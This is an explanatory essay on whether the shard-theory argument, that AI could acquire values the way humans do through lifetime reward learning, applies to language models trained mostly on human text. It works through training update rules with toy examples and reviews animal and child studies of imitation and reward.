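# Whether the Argument from Human Reward Learning Applies to Language Models Trained on Human Text

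## The argument from human learning, and how language models are trained

According to the lifetime-learning argument, an artificial intelligence could acquire decent values through a process comparable to the one by which people acquire theirs. People grow up to care about their children, their friends, a football club, and sometimes strangers or animals. Genes don't specify who a person's friends will be. A newborn has a brain that learns and a set of simple innate rewards, such as sweetness and relief from pain, and about twenty years later these have usually produced an adult who cares about other people. So there is at least one process that leads from simple rewards to caring values.

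The most capable AI systems today are built around language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Training with rewards comes afterwards, and there is less of it. Researchers disagree about whether the argument still applies despite this difference, and much of the disagreement depends on details that the word "training" leaves out.

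### The human case

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made this argument in a series of essays in 2022. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. Both worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to want what its designers intend. Researchers in that field often compared training an AI system to evolution. Natural selection rewards only leaving descendants, yet it produced creatures who use contraception; by analogy, engineers who train a system toward one goal have little idea what it will end up wanting. Turner and Pope thought this compared training to the wrong process, because evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by producing a way of learning that builds each person's values from their own experience.

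On this view, human learning is the only observed process that reliably produces agents who care about things in the world and, often, about one another. *Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview by a research team working on these ideas, calls humans "the only extant example of generally intelligent RL agents" (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward). In its most modest form, the argument is that researchers who want to know how minds come to care about things should study the minds that do. Taken further, it is a reason for optimism about AI.

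Many people are callous, and most treat weaker creatures worse than they treat each other. Defenders of the argument find this variation encouraging. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices' worth of selection, and that person is much kinder than average. If so little selection makes that much difference, a designer who understood the process could presumably go further, just as aircraft rely on the aerodynamics of wings but can lift a ton, which no bird can.

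All of this depends on what the process actually is. Turner and Pope's account of it goes by the name of shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions that switches on in some contexts and not in others, and a person's values, on this account, are the shards that experience has built up. The theory makes three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out largely random. Genes fix its layout and its learning rules and leave the contents to experience.
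- The brain learns by prediction. It guesses what it is about to see or hear and corrects itself when the guess fails, as when you guess what sits at the edge of your vision before you turn your eyes to it.
- Older structures beneath the cortex hand out reward when simple things happen, such as sugar touching the tongue. They cannot recognise a juice pouch, let alone a friend. When they fire, the brain strengthens whatever it was doing just before, a step known as credit assignment.

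Of these assumptions, the one that the cortex starts out largely random is probably the most open to doubt. Twin studies find that many human values are partly heritable, which is some evidence against a blank start, though genes could also produce this heritability by tuning the rewards.

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. At first the baby moves almost at random. Eventually it grabs a pouch and brings it to its mouth, and the sugar activates its reward circuitry. Credit assignment strengthens whatever led to the reward, which may be only a reflex to reach for a pouch in front of it. The baby has also been learning, through prediction, a model of the room in which objects still exist when they are out of sight. One day the pouch is behind the baby, who happens to turn round and see it. The baby reaches for it by reflex, and the reward that follows strengthens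 the turning as well. Now the baby's belief that a pouch is there can trigger behaviour even when it can't see one. After many such rewards the child can plan, for example by remembering the kitchen and heading there. By then the child wants juice, an object in its model of the world, even though its reward circuitry responds only to sugar.

*Shard Theory* uses a lollipop instead of the pouch and suggests that credit assignment might be as crude as strengthening every computation that ran in the past thirty seconds and was not already running before that. Such a rule would also strengthen many irrelevant twitches, but most of them fade because twitching does not reliably lead to the next lollipop.

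The same mechanism has to explain kindness if the argument is to be useful to anyone worried about AI. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the theory, uses the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up or telling a joke. Over time, these thoughts grow into a lasting inclination to seek out the friend. This explanation depends heavily on innate reward, because a smile has to be rewarding, directly or through earlier learning, before anything friendly can grow from it. *Shard Theory* holds that prediction must run alongside reinforcement, which is too sparse a signal on its own to make a random network competent in a complicated world. The overview also acknowledges that the theory has no good account of why people get better with age at working out which of their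 own actions were mistakes, and it lists its predictions about language models among its less confident ones.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train the model in stages by adjusting its parameters.

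Pretraining is the first phase of training and by far the longest. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Few developers publish the text they use, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so they make a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn mostly from web pages along with a large collection of scientific papers. Another 100 billion tokens followed in midtraining, which concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, describes as "knowledge without behavior". It can continue any text plausibly but is hard to direct.

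Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the classic version, in which the model imitates ideal responses that people wrote. The answers don't have to come from people, though. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data also included synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning.

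Qualities such as politeness and tone are hard to train this way because nobody can write down the one correct answer. Preference-based reinforcement trains them through comparison. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method famous in 2022, when people preferred its answers to those of much larger base models. Many developers now have another language model do the ranking, which is cheaper but can pass on that model's biases. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut,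 trains directly on the ranked pairs and needs no reward model.

Reinforcement on checkable tasks replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, and the program checks the result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose this method because every training prompt allowed an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might swamp the signal. The check rewards success at the task and, unlike a friend's smile, doesn't reflect anyone's feelings.

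Developers reorder and skip these stages freely. According to *What Broke & Why*, work on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) often skips preference tuning. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through fine-tuning, DPO and then training on checkable tasks, while an experimental variant called RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Pretraining usually takes much longer than the later stages. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train, with roughly 47 spent on the base model and nine on post-training. Those nine days include repeated runs to try out different settings. The developers later extended the reinforcement stage and got better scores, so the ratio is not fixed. Still, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models that learn from it, treats pretraining as typically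 taking most of the computing power and data.

### Two update rules and a cold evening

Two formulas cover nearly all of this. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning the model minimises the prediction loss:

loss = −log p(next token)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If p was 1, the loss is zero. If p was 0.3, the loss is about 1.2, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and so the update is

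change ∝ gradient of log p(next token)

The gradient is just the list of directions in which to move the parameters so that log p rises fastest.

Reinforcement learning uses the policy gradient:

change ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log p(the model's own output)

The model writes an output for a prompt, and a judge or a program scores it. The baseline is the score that outputs for that prompt usually get. Training makes an output more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

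Take the sentence "I'm cold, so I'll put on my ..." and a toy model that knows three ways to finish it: coat (probability 0.5), jumper (0.3) and sandals (0.2). Behind each probability sits an adjustable score, and let a single update move the scores by exactly the gradient. (Real updates are far smaller and spread over billions of parameters.)

Suppose a language model is choosing among three possible next words and gives "jumper" a probability of 0.3 and the other two 0.5 and 0.2. If the human text continues with "jumper", a gradient step of size 1 on log p(jumper) raises the score of "jumper" by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and lowers each of the other scores by that word's probability. The probability of "jumper" then rises from 0.3 to 0.564.

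Now suppose the model finishes the sentence itself instead of learning from the word on the page. A judge who thinks coats are for outdoors gives jumper 1 point, coat 0.4 and sandals 0. The average, weighted by the model's probabilities, is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, which serves as the baseline. If the model writes "jumper", the weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the model's scores for the words move in the same directions as before, but half as far. If it writes "sandals", the weight is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the model becomes less likely to write it.

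| | coat | jumper | sandals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Human text continues with "jumper" | 0.283 | 0.564 | 0.153 |
| Model writes "jumper", reward 1 | 0.391 | 0.427 | 0.182 |
| Model writes "sandals", reward 0 | 0.571 | 0.310 | 0.119 |

In the last row, most of the probability that sandals lost went to coat, even though the judge likes jumpers best. A low score doesn't show which word would have been better, so where that probability goes depends on the model's existing leanings. The human page, by contrast, showed which word to make more likely.

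Suppose also that the model could write "parka", with a probability of one in a million. Training on the first human-written page that contains the word raises that probability. Reward can't act on the word directly until the model writes it unprompted, which takes about a million tries on average. The delay may be shorter in a real network, where words share parameters and rewarding "jumper" may well make "parka" more likely too. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because the delay still applies to anything far enough from what the model already does.

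So the two rules have one form, a weight times the gradient of a log-probability, and they differ in whose text the model learns from and how that text is weighted:

| Stage | Whose text | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | mostly people's | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | chosen answers by people or other models | 1 on the answer, 0 on the question |
| Preference-based reinforcement | the model's own | predicted human preference, minus a baseline |
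| Reinforcement on checkable tasks | the model's own | pass or fail, minus a baseline |

DPO is the exception, since it learns from ready-made pairs. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) work this out for a family of methods in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*. Fine-tuning has a constant weight of 1. GRPO, a popular reinforcement method, lets the model try the same problem several times and weights each attempt by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

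Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They give failures a weight of zero and successes a weight of 1 divided by the success rate, so the lone success in that group of four gets a weight of 4. Reinforcement then becomes ordinary prediction training on the model's own successful answers. When they trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, on reasoning puzzles, blending the stages gave higher accuracy than running them one after another with the same amount of computing. The division into stages is therefore partly engineering habit.

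The stages of training do not all teach the same kind of thing, even though their algebra is similar. Human text stays fixed while the model learns from it, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own outputs, so whatever it does slightly more often now makes up more of its later training data. The reward is also coarse. The log-probability of a long answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the simplest version of the rule applies one score to every token, including the useless ones, much as if a reward strengthened everything a baby did in the last thirty seconds.

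### Where the comparison comes under strain

In the juice story, reward acts on a mind with very little in it and builds wants from scratch. A language model receives reward late in training, after it has processed trillions of tokens, most of them from people who wanted things, and can continue a sentence about juice, friendship or revenge much as a person would. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it comes to work the way brains do, makes this objection in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He argues that competent human behaviour comes from reinforcement, while the competence of today's language models comes mostly from imitation, through a kind of pretraining that has no counterpart in the brain. Turner had acknowledged early on that starting reinforcement from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways he had not yet tried to analyse.

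Someone can accept every fact in that objection and still think the comparison holds. Shard theory always gave prediction a large role in human learning, and pretraining might simply be the equivalent of that predictive learning in language models, with reward shaping what they have learned. When Pope appeared on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, the host introduced the theory as being about "commonalities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime". A few months earlier, Pope had argued that human values form on principles close to those of deep learning.

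A narrower position applies the comparison with human learning only to the reward stages of training. It sets aside where a model's knowledge came from and considers only which existing tendencies each reward strengthens, as one would with a teenager rather than a newborn. The kind of reward then matters a great deal, and rewarding a model for passing a unit test has little in common with smiling at a person.

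Or arguments about imitation might replace the argument from human learning. If a chatbot behaves decently because it learned from the writing of mostly decent people, the relevant questions are what the text contains, how well good conduct learned from it carries over to situations it never covered, and how long imitation remains the main influence. Byrnes takes roughly this view of current models, but it gives him little comfort about later ones, which he expects to learn mainly from reward.

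The human case may also provide little evidence either way. Humans are one species, and evolution shaped their rewards over a very long time for life among rough equals. A reward function written by an engineer has no such history.

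## Whether the brain turns observation into action as pretraining does

When the next letter in a pretraining text is "a", the update makes the language model more likely to write "a" in the same place. Byrnes thinks people forget how odd this is. In *Foom & Doom 2* he calls it a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, and he argues that nothing in a brain works that way.

When someone listens to a friend talk, their brain predicts the next sound and corrects itself, much as a language model does with the next token. But to say the same words, the listener has to send commands to the tongue, lips and lungs, and the friend's voice doesn't contain those commands. A language model doesn't have to work out a separate set of commands, because it reads and writes in the same tokens. It generates text by sampling from the same probabilities it uses to predict what somebody else wrote.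 For this reason, Byrnes defends the word "hallucination" when a model invents a book title. Critics call this confabulation, but the output of a base model is close to a report of what it expects to see.

People do copy each other, but on Byrnes's account they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and that desire always comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. The effect of an observation therefore depends on what you already care about.

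His other example is a queue. You see Ahmed standing in one, and after a few minutes he gets an ice cream and nobody minds. You have learned that you could join the queue and what would probably happen if you did, but you won't want to join unless you already like ice cream. Byrnes describes this as the difference between "is" and "ought", or between what is the case and what one should do. Watching Ahmed, like watching water run off a cliff, teaches you only what is the case. Even learning how he feels doesn't by itself make you want what he wants, since a hunter can work out what an animal is thinking in order to kill it.

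Most people don't see a queue so neutrally. They feel a bit sorry for Ahmed, or decide that this is a queue for losers, and so add a slight sense of "ought" to the facts. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives. His later essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, describes the one he thinks matters most, which he calls Approval Reward. It fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other, and it makes the other person's pleasure feel good and their displeasure feel bad. It then spreads to times when the other person is absent and you only imagine what they would think. Byrnes suspects that it fires thousands of times a day.

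There are two claims here, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a brain has no direct route from seeing an action to doing it, and the second is that whatever gets people to copy depends on reward.

### Another player's choice as a reward

Psychologists can test the claim about reward by asking which learning rule best predicts how people copy others. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, had people choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, each of which won or lost a point with a fixed probability. Between turns, they saw which symbol another player had picked, but never whether that player won. The other player was really a computer program, which picked the better symbol 80% of the time in its skilled version and 20% in its unskilled version.

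The researchers compared several explanations. Seeing a choice might only nudge the learner's next decision. It might help the learner build a picture of what the other player prefers. Or it might raise the learner's own estimate of the symbol, according to the rule

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α × [1 − Q(d)]

where Q(d) is how valuable the learner thinks the observed symbol is and α is a learning rate. This is the rule for learning from a win, with the other player's choice standing in for the win. If a learner values a symbol at 0.5 and α is 0.2, seeing someone pick it raises the value to 0.6, and seeing it again raises the value to 0.68.

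The rule that treats the other player's choices as wins did best whenever that player was skilled. It best described about 90% of participants in an experiment with 24 people and essentially all of them in one with 44. It also did best when the researchers reanalysed an older experiment with 302 people, though there it fitted only about half of them. The rule succeeded partly because a demonstration affected several later choices, which a rule that changes only the next decision can't explain. People gave the other player's choices less weight than their own wins and losses.

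Participants also mostly ignored the unskilled player, even though they never saw anyone else's results. Najar and colleagues suggest that participants judged the other player by agreement, copying more when that player kept choosing what they themselves already thought best. This is a milder version of the skateboarding example, since the copying depends on how competent the other person seems rather than on admiration.

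The study looks like good evidence for Byrnes, and it does show that copying is selective and that its effects last. But it can't distinguish a learner who has come to value the symbol from one who has just become more likely to choose it. As the researchers acknowledge, adding a bonus to an action, raising its estimated value and simply making it more likely all produce the same behaviour in a single-step task. This limit matters here because pretraining simply makes the observed action more likely.

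There was also almost no gap between seeing and doing. Participants saw an abstract choice and had to make the same choice themselves before continuing, so they didn't have to work out how to move. Making the choice by hand might even have strengthened its influence a little, but that can't fully explain the effect, because participants also copied the unskilled player's choices by hand, with little lasting effect.

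### A finch with a song in its head

A songbird must learn the movements that produce a song as well as how the song sounds. A young male zebra finch usually memorises an adult's song by about 35 days of age, but he cannot yet sing it. He practises for weeks, badly at first, and settles on his final version at around 90 days. If hearing a song directly taught him to sing it, as reading text teaches a language model to write, he would not need to practise.

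Finches practice their songs without being fed for singing well, and researchers have long wondered what guides the practice. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, recorded from 125 neurons in a midbrain area rich in dopamine cells. Brains use dopamine, among other things, to signal that a reward was better or worse than expected. While 26 finches sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over one syllable in a little under half of its repetitions, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake.

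Seventeen of the neurons reacted. Their firing fell by about 75% after a distorted syllable. When the syllable came out clean, they fired about 77% more than usual at the moment the distortion would have come. That burst was larger for a syllable that the computer distorted half the time than for one it distorted a fifth of the time. Dopamine cells respond to juice in much the same way, firing more when the juice is unexpected. But when the researchers played the same recordings to birds that weren't singing, the neurons' firing did not differ between clean and distorted song. The distortion counted as bad only when it resulted from the bird's own attempt to sing.

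Those birds were adults with a finished song. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young males between 61 and 100 days of age, tracking 25 syllables and measuring dopamine in a brain region devoted to song. They compared each attempt at a syllable with the 11 before it. Dopamine rose when an attempt was closer than usual to the bird's eventual adult version, in 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell when an attempt was further away, in all 25. Over the next several hundred attempts, the syllable tended to drift towards the versions that had come with more dopamine. This correlation doesn't prove that dopamine caused the drift, but in earlier experiments on adult birds, researchers triggered dopamine release during high-pitched versions of a syllable, and the birds raised its pitch.

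So a finch seems to learn its song by trial and error, scoring its own attempts internally. This supports both of Byrnes's claims, at least for finches. Kasdin and colleagues compare song learning to how children learn to speak. The comparison is reasonable, since both depend on hearing and on an early period of practice, but nobody has made the same recordings in a toddler.

The score is an odd kind of reward, though, because genes can't fully specify it. They can fix a reward for sugar, as in the juice story, but they can't contain the song of the particular adult a finch grows up with. They must supply something more like an instruction to match that adult. The finch learns how the adult sings by listening, and that becomes its standard for how to sing, without anyone having to approve it.

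It may also be misleading to call this wanting. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in that midbrain area connect to the vocal system, and that these neurons carry the song signal. Bursts of noise that lead a finch to change a syllable can also lead it to prefer the place where it hears them, so a bird can apparently like a noise in one sense while learning to avoid the syllable that triggers it.

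### Copying steps that do nothing

Children's copying looks more automatic. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. A demonstrator first removed a bolt from the top and poked a stick into the hole underneath, where it only hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the stick to get the prize. An onlooker could see that the first poke was useless only when the box was clear.

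The study tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four from nurseries in Scotland. Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box made about 59% of their pokes into the useless hole, and 6% when they moved on to the clear box. Among children who used the boxes in the same order, the share of pokes into the useless hole rose from 71% to 80%.

The children weren't just showing off for the adult. In a pilot, some had said they thought the game was about copying, so the experimenter told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, then left the room. The only camera was behind some toys. The children still poked the useless hole, and they typically put the bolt and door back before calling out, which removed the visible evidence.

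Adults also copy useless steps. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues left a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box with the useless steps included. Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the prize out, 84 copied at least some of those steps. Of the 121 who opened the box without a demonstration, 18 did anything similar. Visitors ranged from 4 to 62 years old, age made no significant difference, and none of them knew they were in an experiment.

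This seems to count against Byrnes, since the useless step earned nothing and nobody was checking, but whether it does depends on why people copy the step. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) set out the main explanations. In one, people assume that anything a person does deliberately must help, even when it looks pointless. That is ordinary reward-seeking with a mistaken belief about the box, and Byrnes's account can easily explain it. In another, people take the demonstration as the proper way to do the thing and think that anyone who skips a step has made a mistake. Approval Reward would explain that, because it is supposed to work even when the other person has left the room.

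Some findings suggest that children imitate partly from a social motive. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) gave 94 children, aged five to eight, tasks with familiar objects that they were unlikely to misunderstand. Older children copied more unnecessary actions, although they should understand such objects better, and they copied a live demonstrator more than one on video. If a child's brain simply turned observation into action, a video should work about as well.

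Other findings fit Byrnes's account less well. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copy an unkind person as much as a kind one until they learn that the task has more than one solution, after which they prefer to copy the kind one. From the skateboarding example, one would expect that preference from the start. Children seem to copy by default when they have no better idea, and whom they like seems to matter only once they have a choice. Byrnes could plausibly reply that copying is usually rewarded, so children learned a general habit of copying long ago. But then a child might now copy without any motive of the sort he describes.

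The review *On the origin of the reward function* also describes an older experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura. Children watched an adult attack a doll, and nobody rewarded or punished the adult. Those children later attacked the doll more than children who had watched no one. One theory in the review is that people have a neural mechanism that copies movements automatically. If that were right, the brain would turn observation directly into action after all. The experiment alone can't show this, because a child who sees an adult hit a doll also learns that hitting it is possible and that no one gets into trouble.

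People sometimes learn what to want, as well as what to do, by watching others. *Cultural Incentive Learning* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five got a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first the discs made no difference to how well they did, but after they watched other children receive the same discs, the discs improved their performance. A person without social drives might have learned the same facts about what other children were getting and stayed indifferent, so the experiment doesn't refute the is/ought point. It does show how little observation some people need before they value something new.

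Grammar raises a similar difficulty, because adults rarely correct children's grammar explicitly. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined transcripts of three young children talking with their parents. Parents' approval of a sentence depended mostly on whether it was true and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. A girl who said "her curl my hair" got approval because her mother was curling her hair. Approval of this kind would teach children to say true things but not to say them grammatically, yet most children learn good grammar.

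So parents' approval probably doesn't teach children grammar. The finches show that a learner can have an internal score with no outside judge, and a child might compare their own sentences with what adults say in the same way. But a child might also learn most of the grammar just by predicting what adults will say next, which is much closer to pretraining. The absence of correction fits both explanations equally well. Accent is a little easier for Byrnes to explain. Children whose parents speak with a foreign accent usually end up sounding like the other children in the neighbourhood, as you'd expect if they wanted to fit in, though they may also hear more of the local speech.

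### Repeating an action because it happened

A study in mice raises a different problem for Byrnes's claim that motivation always goes back to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, part of a deep brain structure that helps to select actions. Dopamine there rose when the mouse moved but hardly responded to the reward, and it didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected.

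The signal was larger when the movement was less predictable. It shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. When they used light to release dopamine there just as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually became more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. The release did not affect the choice already under way, and mice neither preferred nor avoided a place where they received it.

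Greenstreet and colleagues call this an action prediction error, the difference between the action the animal took and how strongly its brain expected it. Pretraining uses the same quantity when it raises the toy model's score for "jumper" by 1 − 0.3. So the brain does have a learning rule that makes an action more likely simply because it occurred. But the animal learns from its own actions, while a model in pretraining learns from words that people wrote.

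| Learner | What the update strengthens | What makes the update larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in pretraining | a token that someone else wrote | the token was unexpected |
| Person in the symbol game | a symbol that another player chose | the other player seems skilled |
| Young finch | the bird's own version of a syllable | it came closer to the target than recent attempts |
| Mouse, tail of the striatum | the mouse's own movement | the movement was unexpected |

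A mouse's brain already has the command for a movement it has just made, so it doesn't need to translate an observation into an action. Learning from another mouse's movement would require that translation. The mouse results also don't show that imitation can work without reward. In a simulation, a learner with only the action signal never mastered the task because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A learner with only the reward signal succeeded, and one with both signals learned faster.

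So in this case reward is needed at first, but not necessarily later. Silencing the region made little difference to a mouse's choices early in training, and the effect grew once the mouse was right about 65% of the time. In monkeys, associations stored in the corresponding region last more than 100 days without reward. Something similar may happen when people imitate. A child might first use a phrase because an older cousin did, then keep it through repetition long after the cousin has stopped mattering to the child. Byrnes's account would explain where the phrase came from, but not why the child still uses it.

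### A reward made out of prediction

The most interesting proposal is that the finch's internal score comes from prediction. In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) simulated a circuit in the bird's hearing system. While the young bird listens to the adult, the circuit learns to predict the song and cancel it, so a familiar song produces little activity. Later, when the bird sings, the circuit cancels whatever matches the memory. The remaining activity reflects the bird's mistakes, and the bird can use it as a negative reward.

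The simulated neurons behaved much like real ones recorded in adult finches, both when noise disturbed the song and after deafening. The error signal could also train a simple reinforcement learner to copy an adult's song, though the learner only had to reproduce the spectrogram, a picture of the sound, which is easier than producing the sound with a throat. *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* (Triesch, 2013) had proposed a similar mechanism for imitation in general, in which the learner builds a sensory model of what a tutor does and then gets an internal reward when its own actions fit that model well.

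If imitation works this way, the only reward it needs is something that strengthens the learner's better attempts. The content comes from prediction, as it does in pretraining. Even dopamine isn't specific to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as errors in predicting rewards. Someone who insists that all imitation comes from reward can probably always find a signal to call reward. The claim is much stronger if reward means sugar or another person's smile, but the finches already contradict that version.

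Learning to predict a song and then being rewarded for matching the prediction differs from pretraining on the same song. Suppose an adult sings a syllable in three ways, 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Pretraining would teach a model to produce all three in those proportions. A learner that has memorised the proportions might instead get a reward equal to the log of the adult's probability of singing whichever version it sings. The rewards are about −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Copying the adult's proportions gives an average reward of −1.03, while singing only the most common version gives −0.69, so the learner drops the other two. If the learner also gets a reward for variety, equal to minus the log of its own probability of singing that version, its best policy is to match the adult exactly. It is an open question whether brains do anything like this.

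Learning from reward also requires attempts. In one of the experiments with distorted song, an adult finch sang the same syllable 49,716 times over 23 days while the researchers pushed its pitch up and down. People fall somewhere between the finch and a language model, which can learn a word just by reading it. A baby babbles for months, and presumably learns from this which movements make which sounds. An adult who has learned this can usually say a new word after hearing it once. So adults can turn observation into action quite directly, but only because of earlier practice, and they still need some reason to speak.

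That last condition may be the largest practical difference between human observation and pretraining. A zoo visitor can walk past the box, and a player can ignore someone who keeps choosing badly, but pretraining gives every token the same weight in the loss, whoever wrote it. A base model learns to write like both the skateboarder you admire and the one you despise, and which one it sounds like depends on the preceding text.

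## Which part of a human life pretraining resembles

Researchers compare pretraining with human development in different ways, although no child learns by reading several trillion tokens and giving each equal weight. How much of a language model's training the lifetime-learning argument covers depends on which comparison they choose. If pretraining corresponds to the learning that children do all day, the model goes through something like a whole childhood, and the argument covers all of its training. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, only the later stages of training resemble a human life, so the argument covers only those. If pretraining corresponds to nothing in human development, the argument can't be applied stage by stage.

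### A childhood of prediction

Pope argued to Filan, the host of AXRP, in 2023 that pretraining resembles childhood. In his view, people get most of their abilities from prediction and reward mainly steers them, much as pretraining builds a language model's abilities before developers add "a little bit of RL on top". Pope finds it striking that engineers ended up with this approach simply because it worked.

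The rates below are an informal estimate, from an online discussion of AI training, of how little reward people get. The totals assume sixteen waking hours a day, and any of these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| What reaches the brain | Estimated rate | Total by age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vision | 1 megabyte a second | 420 terabytes |
| What is left once the brain has reduced its senses to objects and words | 1 kilobyte a second | 420 gigabytes |
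| Moment-to-moment reward | 3 bits a second | 160 megabytes |
| Success or failure at whole tasks | 1 bit a minute | 1 megabyte |

Moment-to-moment reward carries only about one bit for every 2,700 in even the reduced version of experience. This fits Pope's picture, but it doesn't show that reward matters little. A child learns about hot stoves from very few bits. Picking one concept out of a thousand that you already have takes only ten yes-or-no answers, so a small amount of reward information could determine much of what a person wants while teaching them hardly anything about the world.

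The amounts of language differ much more. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day gets through about 220 million words by the age of twenty, and Olmo 3 pretrained on roughly 20,000 times as much text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called this gap a genuine puzzle in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. But Olmo 3's text comes to about 24 terabytes, which falls between the first two rows of the table, so whether the child or the model gets more data depends on whether you count the light that reaches the eye.

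Pope's most direct evidence comes from brain recordings. Researchers record activity in the brain's language areas while someone takes in a text, run the same text through a language model, and fit a linear formula that predicts the brain's activity from the model's internal activity. Trained models predict the recordings much better than models with random parameters, and in some studies they do about as well as the noise in the recordings allows. The match also improved when researchers trained a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. This is decent evidence that brains and models represent language in related ways. It is weak evidence about values, because even a nurse and a con artist, whose values differ, presumably represent a sentence in much the same way.

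Pope also argues that a learner's data affects how it turns out more than its design does. Filan pointed out that this seems to count against Pope's argument, since children and language models get very different data. Pope replied that blind people's morals are much like anyone else's, even though they miss the largest stream of information that sighted people get and evolution probably never adapted humans to blindness. People who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since soon after birth also behave much like everyone else. So he thinks it's "weirdly easy to learn morality" from quite varied data.

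Blind people have the same innate rewards as sighted people, and when they are kind, they can hear their parents smile. Their case shows that values survive a big change in what a person perceives. Pretraining differs from human learning in another way, because it gives a model plenty of description but no reward.

Innate machinery can also do more than provide a little reward. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, which the rats hated. The researchers then injected the rats with a chemical that mimics a severe lack of salt, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, though its salt had never been pleasant. Pope, like Byrnes, thinks genes supply a salt detector and the rat learns which things in its surroundings activate it. When the body runs short of salt, the genes can immediately make those things attractive. Pope sees a rough counterpart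 in a training method that labels pretraining text according to whether it shows good or bad behaviour, so that developers can later ask the model for the good kind. He also likes that this method gives feedback throughout pretraining, as reward does throughout a life, because he thinks it would be absurd for an animal's reward circuitry to switch on only after childhood.

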